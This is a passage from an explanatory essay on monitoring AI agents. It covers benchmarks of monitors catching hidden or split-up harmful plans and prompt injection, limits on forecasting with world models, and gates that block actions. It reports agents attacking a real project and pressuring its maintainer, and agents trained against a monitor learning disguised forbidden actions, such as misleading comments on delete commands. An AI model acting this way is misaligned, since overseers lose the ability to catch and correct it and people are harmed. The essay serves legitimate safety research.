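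OpenAI didn't report the number of situations, the share of bad actions caught or any figures for false alarms. The replays also couldn't reproduce the original sessions exactly, partly because the model's choices vary from run to run. After the test, OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the next several weeks. It had deliberately made the first version of the safeguards cautious and was still trying to reduce unnecessary interruptions. By October, OpenAI was also testing its monitoring on simulated attacks and auditing current internal traffic.

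Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI on the blog thezvi, praised OpenAI for pausing the model and for its candour, but objected that the monitor catches the attempts without removing the motive to make them. He accepts monitoring as a backup for a plausibly aligned model, but argues that more capable models will do things the safeguards' designers did not anticipate. The replay test doesn't resolve this objection, because OpenAI reported how well the safeguards caught bad actions, not how often the retrained model attempted them. OpenAI says that improving the model on the new tests led to safer behaviour in use, but it gave no figures for that either.

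### Recognising a plan from its preparations

A monitor has a harder job when the agent doesn't explain itself and hasn't yet done anything wrong. *PreAct-Bench* tests this with 1,000 trajectories from academia, law, cybersecurity, politics and daily life, paired to show an honest and a dishonest way of doing the same task. In one example, an academic handling admissions publishes the criteria, changes the weights in the scoring guide, and discusses which applicants suit which members of the faculty. These steps are normal, but here they prepare for favouring candidates with ties to particular staff. The benchmark cuts each dishonest trajectory just before the first openly wrong step, and the monitor must predict whether the plan will lead to one.

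It scores the answers with F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Half the cases are dishonest, so a monitor that always answers "unethical" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5. Its F1 is 0.667, which is a better baseline than zero.

| Who or what judged | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| People | 0.907 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.839 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning off | 0.796 |
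| Probe on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B | 0.774 |
| Always "unethical" | 0.667 |
| GPT-4o | 0.613 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning on | 0.588 |
| Qwen3Guard (three sizes) | 0.175 to 0.261 |

Qwen3Guard is a family of guardrail models trained to classify unsafe text. It did worse than a baseline that always gives the same answer, because it missed most of the dishonest plans. The probe did much better than Qwen3Guard but worse than the best language models.

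The human score of 0.907 is probably somewhat too high. The researchers hired annotators with relevant qualifications for a sample of the trajectories, then removed those whose F1 was below 0.3. The remaining annotators agreed with each other only moderately. On complete trajectories, where the wrongdoing is visible, people scored between 0.762 and 0.863, depending on the field. Seeing the wrongdoing is unlikely to make it harder to recognise, so the choice of annotators may partly explain the 0.907.

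Switching on reasoning lowered the score of every Qwen3 model tested, and the largest model's score fell by 0.208. The researchers had a language model sort the errors in the reasoning, and two kinds were most common. The Qwen3 models treated formal procedures as evidence of good intentions, or they approved the steps one at a time and missed the pattern, even though they had read the entire trajectory.

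For some monitors in use, reasoning would be less harmful than the fall in F1 suggests. If 8% of cases were dishonest, turning reasoning on would raise Qwen3-8B's precision from 44.5% to 82.8%, but it would also raise the share of dishonest plans the model missed from 31.8% to 44.5%. An operator with few people to review alarms might well prefer that trade-off. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning raised the share missed from 26.8% to 52.3% and hardly changed precision.

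GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms but missed 30.8% of the dishonest plans. Gemma3-27B missed only 13.9%, but about two-thirds of its alarms would be false at the 8% rate. *PreAct-Bench* defines an informative monitor as one that misses no more than 25% of dishonest plans and has a precision of at least 70%, and no model in its main comparison met both conditions. Most models also needed to see nearly all the preparatory steps to recognise the plan. When Gemma3-27B saw only the first 40% of the steps before the wrongdoing, its average F1 fell to about 0.26.

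GPT-5-mini wrote all the trajectories, and the researchers then removed giveaway phrases such as "frame as" from the dishonest ones. A monitor might still recognise how GPT-5-mini writes about a hidden plan, which would make the test too easy. The trajectories have five to ten steps, while real tasks can run to hundreds. The models tested are no longer the strongest available, so the scores are better evidence of how difficult the task is than of what a current monitor could do.

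### Requests in pieces

A user can also hide a harmful plan from the agent by asking for it in pieces. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define such a "decomposition attack" formally. If $h$ is the harmful goal and $q_1, \ldots, q_k$ are the requests, then

$$q_i \not\models h \text{ for every } i, \qquad \bigcup_i q_i \models h$$

where $\models$ means "is enough to accomplish".

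In 2025, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues built DecomposedHarm, a dataset of harmful plans split into harmless-looking requests. They also proposed a sequential monitor, which evaluates all the requests so far each time a new one arrives. They found that it worked well even on cheap models.

To test this approach, Pramod and colleagues had a model play out the requests as full agent sessions. They tried the nine monitor prompts that Yueh-Han and colleagues had written, allowing a false-positive rate of at most 10%. With five of the prompts, Google's Gemma 4, acting as the monitor, caught between 93% and 95% of the harmful sessions. With the other four, which included worked examples, it gave so many harmless sessions the highest possible score that no threshold could bring the false-positive rate down to 10%.

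Results from Pramod and colleagues' own monitors show more clearly how much history adds. A monitor that judged only the agent's latest message caught 78.4% of the harmful sessions, and one that also saw the full history caught 94.3%. The first figure also shows that many of the steps weren't very innocent on their own. In one session the agent logs in to a company's system with employees' passwords, which a monitor needs little context to object to, even if that step doesn't accomplish the whole goal.

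*PreAct-Bench* is stricter about this, and both models scored lower on it. Qwen3-8B without reasoning had an F1 of 0.864 on DecomposedHarm and 0.727 on the *PreAct-Bench* trajectories. GPT-5.4's scores were closer, at 0.844 and 0.815.

Yueh-Han and colleagues' prompts did badly when Pramod and colleagues tested them on prompt injection. Every session contained a malicious instruction in a tool's output, which the agent obeyed in the harmful sessions and ignored in the harmless ones. The prompts had the monitor judge the text the agent received, which looked much the same in both. With Gemma 4 as the monitor, the chance that a random harmful session scored above a random harmless one was between 50% and 59%, where 50% is guessing. Changing one prompt so that the monitor saw the agent's messages and judged its latest action raised that chance from 51% to 85%. With Qwen3.6, the same change raised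 it from 62% to 99%.

This is good evidence for combining the two approaches. A monitor can use the history to see what an action is part of, and the action itself to see whether the agent has gone along with the plan.

### Computer tasks and ordinary prompts

A monitor can miss a harmful aim, even one the user states openly, once the agent breaks the task into commands. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 52 harmful computer tasks, such as disabling a firewall, with 52 harmful chatbot prompts. Four language models monitored nine agents and caught 83% to 100% of the harmful prompts, depending on the pairing of monitor and agent, but only 58% to 87% of the computer tasks.

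Tian and colleagues think the difference exists because a prompt usually leads to one self-contained answer, whereas a computer task produces a series of ambiguous actions. In one task, the user told the agent to move image files secretly so that someone could steal them later. The commands created a folder and copied pictures into it, which someone might also do to start a backup. The monitor approved the commands when it was given only those, but flagged them when it was also given the instruction and the agent's reasoning.

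For most agents, the monitors did better when they saw more than the agent's commands. But in a task to overheat a computer's processor until the machine shut down, the monitor recognised the sabotage from the commands alone, then concluded that it was a legitimate stress test when it was also given the agent's reasoning. Summarising each interaction and then judging the summaries together improved detection by up to 13%, with larger gains for the stronger monitor.

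The two sets of tasks differ in subject as well as form, so the number of steps may not explain the whole gap. Tian and colleagues also report no false-positive rate for the monitors. A monitor that flagged every use of an administrator's password would catch many of these tasks but would be useless in practice.

### The harm window

Catching a harmful session isn't enough if the alarm comes after the damage. Pramod and colleagues therefore score a monitor on when it raises its first flag. They define a "harm window" with three points in the trajectory $\tau$:

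- $E$ is the first message in which the agent commits to anything harmful.
- $O$ is the message in which it commits to the overall harmful goal.
- $O_{\text{exec}}$ is the first tool call at or after $O$, which carries out that goal.

The window runs from $E$ to $O_{\text{exec}}$. If the first flag comes at message $t^*$, the monitor's score for a harmful session is

$$\text{credit} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } E(\tau) \le t^* \le O_{\text{exec}}(\tau) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

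One session has 72 messages, numbered from 0. The agent drafts a phishing email at message 14 and commits to sending it at message 25. It collects the passwords that come back, logs in to the company's system, and gathers financial information. At message 67 it commits to emailing this information to the attacker, and it sends the email at message 68. The window therefore runs from 25 to 68. Flags at message 14 (too early) and message 71 (too late) both score zero.

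The table gives results with Gemma 4 as the monitor and a false-positive rate of at most 10%. The "in window" columns give the share of harmful sessions that were first flagged inside the window.

| What the monitor judged | Split requests: caught | Split requests: in window | Prompt injection: caught | Prompt injection: in window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's latest message alone | 78.4% | 33.4% | 81.5% | 62.4% |
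| Purpose of the whole conversation | 95.6% | 16.6% | Too many false alarms | Too many false alarms |
| Agent's latest action, with full history | 94.3% | 43.3% | 99.7% | 94.9% |
| Suspicious quotations taken from the history | 93.2% | 49.5% | 99.5% | 90.0% |

On split requests, the best monitor raised its first flag inside the window in only about half of the harmful sessions. That figure is optimistic because Pramod and colleagues chose the threshold after seeing the results. When they set the threshold in advance using separate harmless sessions, the same monitor's share fell to 37.8%. Its first flag came too early in 52.0% of the harmful sessions and too late in 1.9%.

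Early flags can be correct. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 of them and found that 18 fell on preparation, such as drafting a phishing email or searching for someone's login details. Two fell on steps that were already harmful, so the labeled window started too late. Only one had nothing harmful behind it. Most people would probably want a monitor to flag the phishing email at message 14, before the agent sent it.

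Placing the window also takes some judgement. Claude Opus 5 chose the starting points for the split requests, and a second model chose exactly the same point in 27 of 40 sessions. Starting the window four messages earlier raised the monitors' shares by 14 to 27 percentage points. The low scores therefore reflect both the monitors' difficulty in locating harm and a strict view of when they should intervene. Late and early flags both score zero, but a late flag may come after a company's data has been stolen, while an early flag on a harmful session mainly stops work that nobody should want finished.

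### Acting on a suspicion

Flagging people for early steps that look suspicious harms honest people, because they make the same preparations as dishonest ones. Suppose one admissions process in 1,000 hides a plan to favour certain candidates, and a monitor flags a pattern that appears in 60% of the dishonest processes and 3% of the honest ones. Only about 2% of its flags would be correct, with about 50 honest processes flagged for each dishonest one.

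The expected-loss rule can guide the response to such a flag. If the plan would cause a loss of 1,000, a 2% chance of it means an expected loss of 20. Stopping the admissions process might cause a loss of 50, which is more than the expected loss from the plan. Having someone look at the records might cause a loss of 1, which is worthwhile if it would probably expose the plan. A weak suspicion can therefore justify closer attention without justifying a block. Asking the user is useful when an agent may have strayed from the user's wishes, but not when the plan is the user's own.

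A monitor that blocks on suspicion may also stop an agent that was about to refuse. Pramod and colleagues tested this with copies of harmful sessions, changed so that the agent refuses at the point where it would first have committed to harm. Monitors that judged the agent's latest action with the full history still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies on most models, because of the preparation that came before. Monitors that judged the purpose of the conversation flagged 82% to 99% on nearly all models, and usually scored the refusal itself as highly suspicious. Whether these are false alarms depends on whether the monitor is meant to judge the user, who asked for something harmful, or the agent, which stopped short of doing it.

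A monitor can often wait to block an agent until the step that would do the damage. In the customer-feedback example, it can let the agent read the records and save its notes, then check the file before the email goes out. It needs a record of what the agent read, but it doesn't have to predict the leak several steps ahead. Similarly, in the case of OpenAI's contest entry, the agent's instructions limited it to Slack, so a monitor with a record of those instructions could have blocked the GitHub submission without working out its purpose.

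Waiting works only if there is a decisive step and the monitor has access to it. An agent might leave a confidential file in a shared folder, and another company's agent might publish it a week later. In the admissions example, a real committee could favour its candidates through dozens of small decisions, none of them openly wrong. Someone could review the whole plan in advance, and people reject plans more often than single prompts, but a dishonest plan would look reasonable too. To prevent this kind of harm, a monitor has to forecast where the steps are leading.

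## Whether forecasts are accurate enough and make agents safer

A monitor that forecasts where a plan leads has to predict many steps ahead, and its predictions get less reliable with each step. Even an accurate forecast prevents harm only if the agent acts on it or a gate uses it to block the agent.

### How errors grow with the horizon

Suppose a world model's prediction of the next state is off by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation, whatever the current state. The probability it gives to any event at the next step is then within $\varepsilon$ of the true one. To predict several steps ahead, the model treats each predicted state as the starting point for the next prediction. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the resulting build-up of error as the "compounding error phenomenon". If $P_t$ is the true distribution of states after $t$ steps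 and $\hat{P}_t$ is the predicted one, each step keeps the earlier error and adds at most $\varepsilon$:

$$\text{TV}(P_{t+1}, \hat{P}_{t+1}) \le \text{TV}(P_t, \hat{P}_t) + \varepsilon$$

If the forecast starts from the true state, its error is zero at first and at most $h\varepsilon$ after $h$ steps. The same limit applies to the estimated chance of harm:

$$|\hat{p}_h - p_h| \le h\varepsilon$$

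With $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $h = 20$, the estimate can be off by 0.02 × 20 = 0.4, or 40 percentage points. A forecast of a 10% chance of harm could then mean a true chance anywhere from 0% to 50%. A more careful calculation lowers the limit to 33 points, since $1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 0.33$, which is still far too large for most decisions. In the database example, where the monitor should block a restart if the chance of an outage exceeds 1%, an error of 2 points is too large even for a single step. To guarantee that a 20-step estimate is within half a point, the one-step error could be at most 0.025 points.

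These limits describe the worst case. Errors at different steps can cancel out, and many of a world model's mistakes, such as miswording a confirmation message, have nothing to do with harm. But a model with a small error can still miss every harmful outcome. If an action fails disastrously 2% of the time and the model always predicts success, its error is only 0.02.

A long forecast also has to predict what the agent itself will do. *When to Trust Your Model*, a study of simulated robots, accounts for this with a second error term. Let $\varepsilon_m$ be the error about the environment and $\varepsilon_\pi$ the error about the agent's choice at each step. The analysis in *When to Trust Your Model* (2019) then limits the total error to

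$$h(\varepsilon_m + \varepsilon_\pi) + \varepsilon_\pi$$

With $\varepsilon_m = 0.02$, $\varepsilon_\pi = 0.03$ and $h = 20$, this limit comes to 1.03, but total variation can never exceed 1, so the limit no longer rules anything out. In the robot study, the second kind of error arose because the agent had changed since it produced the world model's training data. A forecast monitor would have the same problem whenever a developer upgraded the agent.

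Checking every action limits the build-up of forecast errors, because each new forecast starts from what has actually happened. In the robot study, which used a world model to train the agent, predicting a single step from real states gave much of the benefit, while 500-step predictions were too inaccurate to be useful. A monitor therefore needs to forecast many steps ahead mainly when intervening at the harmful step would be too late.

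World models often do worse in practice than the linear limit suggests. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests that the accumulation of errors isn't the main cause. Developers often train the models to minimise a different one-step error from the one in the theory. A model that always places a robot one millimetre from its true position has a small distance error, but its total variation error is 1 because the state it predicts never occurs.

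### How accurate language models are

For text, the share of predictions that exactly match the real result is a better guide to total variation. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured this share in five text environments, both for large commercial models prompted to predict the environment's next response and for two small open models trained on records of real interactions. To test whether the trained models stayed accurate over whole tasks, the researchers had an agent work through a task entirely inside the world model, then replayed its actions in the real environment. The consistency ratio is the success rate of these replays divided by the agent's success rate when it acts directly in the real environment.

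| Environment | Best prompted model, exact matches | Trained Qwen2.5-7B, exact matches | Average consistency ratio, trained Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 77.0% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| Science experiments (SciWorld) | 73.1% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| Text games (TextWorld) | 49.1% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| Shopping website (WebShop) | 66.1% | 79.1% | 0.67 |
| Tool calls (StableToolBench) | 0.0% | 48.9% | Not measured |

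In a deterministic environment, the share of wrong predictions equals the average one-step error in total variation. On the household tasks, the trained model's error was 0.13%, which bounds the error over 20 steps at about 2.6 percentage points. On the shopping website, it was about 21%, so the bound exceeds 100% after five steps. Exact matching also counts harmless differences in wording as errors, which probably explains why the text games combined a low match rate with a high consistency ratio.

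Agents that work with files, email and websites face tasks more like those in the last two rows than those in the first two. Much of the difficulty with the shopping website came from search results, which the world model had to invent. When Li and colleagues supplied the real search results at the start, the consistency ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. A monitor usually has some real observations to start from, so it may do better than the average of 0.67, at least until the agent's next search.

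The world models were also less reliable with agents unlike the one in their training data, which Li and colleagues had collected with GPT-4o. On the shopping website, the ratio for GPT-4o-mini was only 0.16, though that agent rarely succeeded in the real environment either. In a smaller test on the science tasks, training on records from four agents instead of GPT-4o alone raised the ratio for GPT-4o-mini from 0.49 to 0.81. This is a problem for monitoring because good forecasts matter most when the agent does something unusual, and records of ordinary, competent work contain few such cases.

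Li and colleagues also tested a forecast check on an irreversible action, paying for an item on the shopping website. The agent first simulated the purchase and went ahead only if the world model predicted success. With up to two checks allowed, all seven agents succeeded more often, six of them by between 1 and 6 percentage points. GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 17.7% to 33.3%, but only to 25.6% with up to 50 checks. The researchers did not test agents that paused to reconsider without a forecast, so some of the gain may have come from the pause.

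### Missed risks behind high accuracy

Besides predicting the next response, a monitor has to recognise which results are dangerous. Zhao and colleagues tested this directly with seven models, using recorded trajectories from two benchmarks. HarnessAudit covers digital work with limits on which tools, files and information the agent may use, and IS-Bench covers household chores in a simulator. Each model had to predict the risk of one target action, which ranged from the proposed action itself to the sixth action in the digital tasks, or the third in the household tasks.

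Models often had high accuracy but poor recall. Most of the actions were harmless, so a model could miss many risks and still be right most of the time. Some models with lower accuracy had steadier recall, so choosing a predictor by its accuracy could mean choosing one that misses more risks.

For several models, recall fell sharply after the first target, even when accuracy stayed about the same. The first target is the action the agent has just proposed, which an action monitor could also judge, so the drop came when forecasts had to add something an action monitor couldn't. However, Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate agents' environments, kept comparatively stable recall when it judged the target action directly, and some models' scores recovered at later steps.

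Simulating the intermediate steps didn't reliably help. With Qwen3.5-27B and the full rules, step-by-step simulation gave higher accuracy at the sixth action than a direct judgement, but lower recall. That fits SafePred's design, which avoids such simulations. Giving a model the task's full rules could improve its recall, so part of the problem was missing information about what counted as a violation.

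The scoring probably exaggerates how much the later errors would matter in use. Each prediction was about one specific action, so a model that expected a leak at the fourth action would be scored wrong on both actions if the leak came at the fifth. But a monitor that stopped the agent because of that forecast would still have prevented the leak.

### Optional and enforced forecasts

Zhao and colleagues then ran agents on both benchmarks with no forecasts, with optional forecasts, and with enforced forecasts. In the optional condition, agents could request these forecasts and were free to ignore them. In the enforced condition, a gate sent risky actions back for revision and checked the replacements. The same model normally served as both agent and world model.

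For the digital tasks, the table gives scores out of 100 for following the rules and for completing the work. For the household tasks, it gives the percentage of runs in which the agent finished the chore and the benchmark confirmed that it did so safely. Each cell lists the results with no forecasts, optional forecasts and enforced forecasts, in that order.

| Agent | Digital: safety adherence | Digital: task completion | Household: confirmed safe success |
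|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.81 / 73.40 / 85.10 | 83.63 / 84.42 / 82.41 | 22.98 / 24.22 / 22.36 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.51 / 70.12 / 72.20 | 88.07 / 88.21 / 88.16 | 20.38 / 20.00 / 32.98 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.41 / 62.54 / 74.50 | 85.69 / 84.22 / 77.26 | 28.29 / 28.86 / 21.15 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.51 / 75.12 / 78.29 | 89.81 / 83.31 / 85.15 | 27.50 / 22.00 / 26.00 |

In the digital tasks, optional forecasts lowered safety adherence for Qwen3.5-27B and GLM-5.3-Flash and raised it for the other two agents. Enforced forecasts raised it for all four, but GLM-5.3-Flash's task completion fell by more than eight points. In the household tasks, enforced forecasts made Gemini-3.7-Flash safer and GLM-5.3-Flash less safe, and had little effect on the other two agents.

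Some of these differences are too small to mean much. GPT-5.6-Terra's safe success in the household tasks was 5.5 points lower when forecasts were available, even though it never requested one. The drop must therefore have come from chance or from the presence of the tool. In the digital tasks, three runs of Qwen3.5-27B without forecasts had adherence scores of 76.81, 77.40 and 78.79, a spread of 1.98 points. Gemini-3.7-Flash's gain of 2.69 points from enforcement is only slightly larger than that spread.

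The results for Qwen3.5-27B are more convincing because they held with three different world models. Optional forecasts lowered its adherence by 3.4 to 5.9 points, while enforced forecasts raised it by 2.7 to 8.3 points. The largest gain came when Qwen3.5-27B made its own forecasts.

Enforcement raised the average number of tokens per task from about 135,000 to 850,000 (6.3 times as many) in the digital tasks, and from about 45,000 to 141,000 (3.2 times as many) in the household tasks. Each check requires the world model to read the history and the rules, and each rejection means another proposal and another check.

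The optional forecasts did little to make agents safer, partly because agents often didn't ask for them. Agents consulted the world model in 25% to 47% of the digital runs and at most 16% of the household runs. In digital tasks, consulting it usually changed what agents did but seldom made their actions safer. The agent's next action differed from its proposed one about nine times in ten, while the recorded rate of unsafe actions becoming safe was between 0% and 20%.

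Agents also treated forecasts of zero risk as confirmation of their existing plans. In one run, an agent working as a compliance analyst prepared a formal report and requested a forecast because the filing couldn't be undone. The world model predicted no violations, and the agent filed the report unchanged. The benchmark then recorded a breach of an access rule. A mistaken forecast like this could make an agent less careful than having no forecast, which may explain the lower adherence of Qwen3.5-27B.

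### Accurate foresight that agents don't use

Wrong predictions can't be the whole explanation. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave agents an exact copy of the environment as a world model for interactive tasks, so its predictions were always correct. The agents could try an action in the copy before taking it for real. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake without falling in, finding a place in a building, moving objects with a robot arm and solving box-pushing puzzles.

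Access to the copy lowered the average success rate for six of the nine models, left one unchanged and raised two by one or two percentage points. Llama-4-Maverick tried actions in the copy in 99.6% of tasks, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. GPT-5 did so in 21% of tasks, and its success rate rose from 47% to 48%. But GPT-5's results varied by task, and its success rate on the frozen lake rose from 77% to 89%.

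Requiring agents to simulate before acting worsened average results on all four kinds of task. Agents got stuck in loops or kept replanning without making progress. They also tended to simulate one idea to confirm it instead of comparing several. Qian and colleagues found that agents succeeded less often on tasks where they ran more simulations, although they may have run more because they were already confused.

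These experiments measured success rather than safety, and they used older models. But the newer agents tested by Zhao and colleagues also asked for forecasts rarely and used them poorly. Developers could train agents to use simulations better, as Qian and colleagues recommend. Until such training works, better world models alone won't make optional forecasts a dependable safeguard.

An agent may also fail to act on a danger it can already recognise. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). It submitted malicious code and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

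*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the situation in a simulation and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. After about four additions, the model usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm real people and was out of scope. It still attacked in every run, even with 16 additions. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where they said that doing so would cause harm. This result depended partly on the question, since asking only whether the maintainer was real gave clear evidence of a mismatch between answers and actions in just three models.

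A separate monitor with the power to block actions could help here, as with the harmful bookings in *SEAM*, even if it ran on the same model as the agent. But it would have to assess the evidence independently. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated, and a monitor that accepted this reasoning would probably approve the attack.

### Why blocking helps

Enforced forecasts don't rely on the agent to follow them, but they could help in several ways. The gate might block the harmful actions, the explanation might help the agent find a safer action, or the agent might break fewer rules only because it gets less done. Zhao and colleagues investigated these possibilities by changing the feedback in the digital tasks.

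Four of their changes kept the world model's yes-or-no verdict but removed its explanation, replaced it with unrelated text, replaced it with filler of about the same length, or garbled its key words. A fifth change, full inversion, reversed the verdict as well, so the gate tended to block actions the world model rated safe and allow those it rated risky. In a final test, they replaced the forecast with the actual result of running the action in a sandbox.

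The safety scores need a baseline because an agent can raise them by declining tasks, which breaks no rules but completes nothing. Suppose Qwen3.5-27B worked without forecasts but declined a random share $x$ of its tasks. Its adherence score would be about $76.81 + 23.19x$, and its completion score about $83.63(1-x)$. The last column shows its completion score if it declined just enough tasks to match the adherence in each row.

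| Feedback to Qwen3.5-27B | Safety adherence | Task completion | Completion if it declined tasks at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.81 | 83.63 | 83.63 |
| Normal forecast | 85.10 | 82.41 | 53.7 |
| Unrelated explanation, verdict kept | 88.56 | 71.92 | 41.3 |
| Full inversion | 90.13 | 13.67 | 35.6 |
| Sandbox result | 84.71 | 78.30 | 55.1 |

Full inversion, in which the gate blocks whatever looks safe, had the highest safety score, but the agent completed almost nothing because most of an agent's actions are harmless. Under inversion, Gemini-3.7-Flash had a perfect adherence score and a completion score of 4.70. A high safety score alone is therefore poor evidence that a monitor can recognise danger.

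Normal forecasts did much better than declining tasks at random, while fully inverted forecasts did worse. This suggests that the world model's verdicts contained information about risk and that enforcement did more than slow the agent down.

Replacing the explanation with unrelated text raised adherence by another 3.46 points but lowered completion by 10.49. The explanation seems to have helped this agent mainly to find another way to finish the job. GLM-5.3-Flash also had higher adherence and lower completion when the explanation was missing, unrelated or garbled. The same changes lowered both scores for Gemini-3.7-Flash, so its safety did depend on what the explanation contained.

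Zhao and colleagues conclude that safety gains can persist when predictions are corrupted. Their results support this for corrupted explanations, but most of their changes left intact the verdict, which is the part of the prediction the gate uses. A stricter test would block the same share of actions as the gate does, but at random, and still ask the agent to revise them. If adherence rose just as much, the benefit would come from interrupting the agent, not from the predictions.

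The sandbox results put a limit on how much agents could gain from more accurate single-step forecasts. For Qwen3.5-27B and GLM-5.3-Flash, feedback from running the action led to slightly lower adherence than the forecast did. For Gemini-3.7-Flash, it raised adherence from 72.20 to 82.38 and completion from 88.16 to 89.70. All three agents still committed some violations. The sandbox tests one action with the safety checks available at that moment, so it can miss harm that depends on what the agent does later.

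A run from the household tasks shows that a correct warning can fail to prevent harm. The agent was about to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action and returned feedback to switch off the strip. The agent tried, but the simulator didn't allow it, so the agent proposed to pour again. The world model identified the same hazard but scored the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, partly on the grounds that careful pouring could manage the danger. The gate let the action through, and the run failed both the safety check and the task.

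The forecast included the hazard, but the monitor had no safe alternative to offer. It then judged the action less strictly, even though the action was just as dangerous as before. A gate could avoid this by recording why it blocked an action and refusing to approve it until that reason no longer applies.

### The case for enforced forecasts after these results

Supporters of forecast monitors can accept most of this evidence and argue that the failures of optional forecasts are a reason to enforce them. In the digital tasks, enforced forecasts raised safety adherence for all four agents, by an average of 6.7 points, while task completion fell by an average of 3.6 points. Each agent still completed more tasks than it would have by declining tasks at random until it reached the same adherence. The difference was about 29 points for Qwen3.5-27B and between 8 and 16 points for the others.

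Predictors are also getting better. In tests by Li and colleagues, small models that had been trained were much more accurate than far larger models given only a prompt. Accuracy levelled off after about 20,000 trajectories in the structured environments and about 70,000 on the shopping website. For tool calls, it was still rising at 160,000 examples, the most tested. The household world model also stayed reliable in rooms with new layouts and in kinds of room not in its training data. These results suggest that developers can train a useful predictor for a particular company's systems if they have enough records of agents using them.

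General progress in language models may not be enough without that training. When Li and colleagues prompted models without examples, GPT-5 matched the next response on the science tasks 13.1% of the time, while the older GPT-4o did so 45.8% of the time. Three examples raised GPT-5 to 49.4%, so format probably explains part of the gap. But how well a model performed as an agent did not reliably indicate how accurately it predicted responses.

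The amount of computation is easier to reduce. Lin and colleagues' DreamGuard already makes checks much faster. Its gate also acts directly on the risk score, so the agent doesn't have to interpret a forecast. A developer could reduce computation further by checking only actions that change something or are hard to undo.

The household results are harder for proponents to answer, because enforcement did not make three of the four agents safer. Proponents could argue that the world models contained too little information about physical hazards, or that the agents had too few safe alternatives, as with the power strip. Both explanations are plausible, but a monitor that works on office tasks may not work elsewhere.

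The gains in the digital tasks also do not show that forecasting is better than judging the action. Zhao and colleagues compared enforced forecasts with having no external monitor, and an action monitor behind the same gate might have raised adherence just as much. The live test of DreamGuard came closer to comparing the two approaches, and TS-Guard, which has no world model, kept the agent safe almost as often as DreamGuard did.

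## What happens when agents are trained against the monitor

The live tests of DreamGuard and TS-Guard used an agent that had already finished its training. A developer can also use a monitor's verdicts in training, so that the agent proposes fewer bad actions. The usual method is reinforcement learning (RL). The agent attempts many tasks, receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what earned a high reward. If the monitor's approval is part of the reward, the agent learns to do whatever earns approval, which may not be what the developer wanted.

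Suppose an agent has three ways of doing a task, and forbidden actions earn nothing if the monitor recognises them. These numbers are invented:

| Way of doing the task | Share of attempts before training | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted | 90% | 0.6 |
| Forbidden and recognisable | 9% | 0 |
| Forbidden but disguised | 1% | 0.9 |

At first, the monitor catches 90% of forbidden attempts. Assume that each round of training multiplies each method's share of attempts by its reward, then rescales the shares to total 100%. After one round, the agent has dropped the recognisable method, and the monitor catches none of the forbidden attempts that remain. The disguised method makes up 39% of attempts after ten rounds and 97% after twenty. The monitor raises no alarms during this time, which a developer could easily mistake for success.

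Training removed the 9% of attempts that the monitor detected. It made matters worse overall only because the agent sometimes used a disguised method that the monitor missed and that earned more reward than honest work. A gate that sends blocked actions back for revision applies a little of the same pressure within a single task, because the agent can keep proposing actions until one passes.

### Approval-directed agents

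An agent that earns its reward from a judgement of its actions learns to take actions that look good. Paul Christiano argued in 2014 that this could be safer than rewarding good outcomes, and called the result an "approval-directed" agent. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, in which Christiano revisits the proposal, gives the rule. The agent picks the action

$$a^* = \arg\max_a V(a)$$

where $V(a)$ is how good the human operator would consider the action $a$ to be, on reflection. A goal-directed agent would instead pick the action that it expects to lead to the best outcome by some fixed measure.

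Christiano favors having an overseer rate actions partly because the developer's mistakes would do less harm. A capable agent given a slightly wrong goal may pursue it and resist correction, whereas an agent whose actions are rated carelessly will probably just do mediocre work, and someone will notice. The overseer also has to evaluate only the next action, not the whole future.

The overseer may still forecast consequences when rating actions, and Christiano recommends a higher rating for whichever action the overseer expects to turn out better. The size of the ratings also affects what the agent does. In one of Christiano's examples, an agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, the agent expects 0.99 for driving across and 0.01 for staying put, so it drives. If driving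 onto a collapsing bridge would get −1,000 instead of 0, the expected rating for crossing falls to about −9, and the agent stays put.

The drawback is that the agent's performance is limited by the overseer's ability to recognize good actions. In chess, it would play the moves that the overseer thinks are good, even if it could find better ones. If the agent searches widely enough, it may also find an action whose description misleads the overseer. Christiano proposes keeping the overseer more capable than the process that generates the actions, for instance by giving it AI assistance that improves along with the agent.

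In the disk-space example, an agent trained on a monitor's approval might learn to add a comment such as "remove temporary files" to every delete command, which misleads the monitor in a single action. It might also learn to move `/data/old` into a folder called `tmp` and delete it from there. Ordinary RL would reinforce this extra step because it makes the monitor more likely to approve the later deletion.

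### MONA's short-sighted training

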